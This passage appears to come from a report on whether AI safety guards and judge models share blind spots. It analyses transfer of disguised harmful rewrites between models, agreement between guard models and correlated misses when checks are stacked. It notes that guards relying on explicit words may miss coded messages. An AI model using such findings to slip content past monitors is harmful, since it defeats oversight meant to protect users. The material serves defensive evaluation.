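| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 48.7% | 35.2% | 21.0–48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 25.2–52.9% |
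| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 39.6% | 27.8–52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 27.5–52.5% |

Jian and colleagues summarise each row by dividing the second success rate by the first, which gives 0.657 for GPT-5.5 and Claude. This ratio equals the share of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 that also worked on Claude only if every rewrite that beat Claude also beat GPT-5.5. The share could be as low as 0.35, and it would be 0.50 if the models' errors were independent. The ratio therefore doesn't prove that their errors are correlated.

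The readability condition adds some overlap even if the two models share no weakness, because a rewrite that has lost its harmful meaning counts as unsuccessful against both, whatever the models output. Suppose 80% of the rewrites aimed at GPT-5.5 were readable, and the two models' errors on those were independent. The joint success rate would then be 0.766 × 0.503 / 0.8, or 48%, compared with 38.5% without the condition and a maximum possible rate of 50.3%.

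The increase in miss rate over the original items is better evidence of a common weakness. Claude missed 36.2% of the originals but 50.3% of the rewrites aimed at GPT-5.5. Across the six rows, models' miss rates were 14 to 21 points higher than on the originals when the rewrites were aimed at another model, and 36 to 41 points higher when the rewrites were aimed at them directly. A disguise that works on one company's model therefore partly works on another's, but much less well than one made for that model. No models in the test had a common base, so it can't show whether disguises transfer better between models that do.

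### Agreement between three guards

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of three guards on the same 308,308 English web sentences, which came from pages that mention people's gender or region of origin. The guards were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard 8B and MD-Judge, which comes from the makers of the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark. The paper measured agreement beyond chance with kappa (κ).

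| Guards | Base models | κ |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 | 0.604 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | 0.301 |

The three guards have different base models, yet one pair agreed about twice as strongly as the other two pairs, so a shared base cannot explain the higher agreement. Stranisci and colleagues point to the guards' lists of harm categories. Llama Guard's list comes from Meta's usage policy and includes intellectual property and privacy, while the other two guards have broader lists that the researchers place in an academic tradition. On sentences that none of four older content filters had flagged, intellectual property and privacy accounted for 68.6% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts.

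This is a better explanation of Llama Guard's disagreement than of the agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. On the same sentences, three-quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe verdicts concerned representation and toxicity, whereas Qwen3Guard's were spread over non-violent crime, politics and sexual content. A simpler explanation for their agreement may be that both react to sexual vocabulary. Each one's agreement with a plain list of sexual words was about κ = 0.50, compared with 0.25 for Llama Guard. If two guards rely on the same explicit words, both may miss a message that replaces those words with code.

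Different flag rates also lower κ. Among sentences that mention cisgender people, Llama Guard flagged 21.5%, MD-Judge 33.0% and Qwen3Guard 43.6%. At these rates, κ for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard could not exceed about 0.52, even if Qwen3Guard flagged everything that Llama Guard did. Llama Guard and MD-Judge could reach 0.71, so their low agreement needs another explanation, plausibly the category lists.

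The audit is mostly about false alarms. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guards flagged. This isn't a false positive rate, because the annotators were deciding what to remove from a training set and the sample contained extra disagreements. Still, most of the flagged text was probably harmless, and agreement on harmless text can't show whether two guards miss the same harmful items. All three guards shared one error despite having different base models. They flagged sentences that mention transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people.

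### Shared errors among general models

Researchers have studied overlapping errors more thoroughly in general language models than in guard models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

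The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. Most guards are small, so this trend might mean they share fewer errors than frontier models do. But results on exam questions are weak evidence about slang, where a small model's missing vocabulary could matter more than its reasoning.

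Kim and colleagues (2025, not the KoAGE team) analyzed more than 350 models and also found that better models make mistakes that are more alike. According to Gorbett and colleagues, the analysis found that models agreed more on wrong answers within families than between them, as expected if the inheritance claim is true.

Gorbett and colleagues then measured how much using models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave the same true and false statements to 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained probes on each model's activations to judge whether the statements were true, and counted how often the probes for two models both accepted the same false statement. The table compares pairs of models within and between families for two types of probe.

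| Probe | Error correlation, same family / different families | False statements that both accepted, same / different |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 / 0.26 | 9.8% / 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 / 0.35 | 8.4% / 8.9% |

Models from different families had less correlated errors, but they were both wrong almost as often as models from the same family. By the formula for J, if two models each accept 20% of false statements, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25% instead of 20%, the joint rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. The joint rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate partner matters far more than choosing one from another family.

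These results are the closest available substitute for a comparison of guards grouped by base model. They are an imperfect one because accepting a false statement is different from passing a coded threat, and models with the same family name don't all share the same pretraining. If the same pattern holds for guards, sharing a base model would make their errors somewhat more similar but would explain only a small part of the misses they have in common.

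A model's family name is also only a rough guide to how it behaves. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead measured how well a compression program could shrink different models' answers together, using 38 models and 100 open-ended prompts. Models whose answers shared less structure were modestly less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks (an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and ability). Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs longer answers than a guard's one-word verdict, but an operator could apply it to the guards' base models.

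*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of pretraining data, the individual pretraining run and the random seed used in later training. Small chat models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between models from separate runs was 0.81 with the same data and 0.78 with different data. These results support the idea that fine-tuned models inherit specific weaknesses from a shared base, but they also show substantial overlap between models without one.

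That experiment gave all its models the same safety training, but companies that build guards from a common base don't use the same safety training. Shared fine-tuning data can matter even when the bases differ. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned eight language models from different families on one set of financial news and found widespread correlations between their errors. They tested all eight on the same items, so some of the correlation must come from how hard the items were. For models with a common base, they defined correlation by average performance on different test sets, which can't show whether the models miss the same items.

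### What a second guard would add

If an operator blocks whatever either guard flags, the joint miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get through. Adding a second guard can also increase false alarms. Two guards that each wrongly flag 10% of harmless messages will together flag between 10% and 20% of them. The operator could instead use only the first guard and lower its threshold until it produced as many false alarms as the pair. The second guard is worth adding only if the pair catches more harmful messages than the first guard would at that lower threshold.

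Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the value of a second check on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked, four language models acting as judges, and a set of 174 text-matching rules. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

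Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln(J) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the guards in the opening example, with miss rates of 40% and a joint rate of 30%, n is also about 1.3. For the rules and one judge, n is about 2.1, so the second check helped as much as a fully independent one would have.

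The judges came from two companies. Under Yang's stricter definition of a miss, every pair of judges had significantly correlated errors, so using a model from a different company did not guarantee independent errors. Item difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap in the judges' errors, depending on how Yang measured it, and the data could not show what caused the rest.

A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that three judges had missed. For each group of three judges, a crude blocklist that missed 86% of the actions on its own caught two or three that the group had missed.

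*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit from a second company's model in a different task, in which language models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original one.

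These results suggest choosing a second guard by which harmful items it catches that the first one missed. A different base model may help, but so may different fine-tuning data or a different policy. In the Taiwanese test, blocking everything that either Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard flagged would have removed some misses but added false alarms, mostly on political prompts.

A guard with a different base model may add very little on slang that appeared after both training cutoffs. A guard with a later cutoff or a regularly updated list of terms seems more likely to help. But lists have limits, as Yang's rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they did not target.
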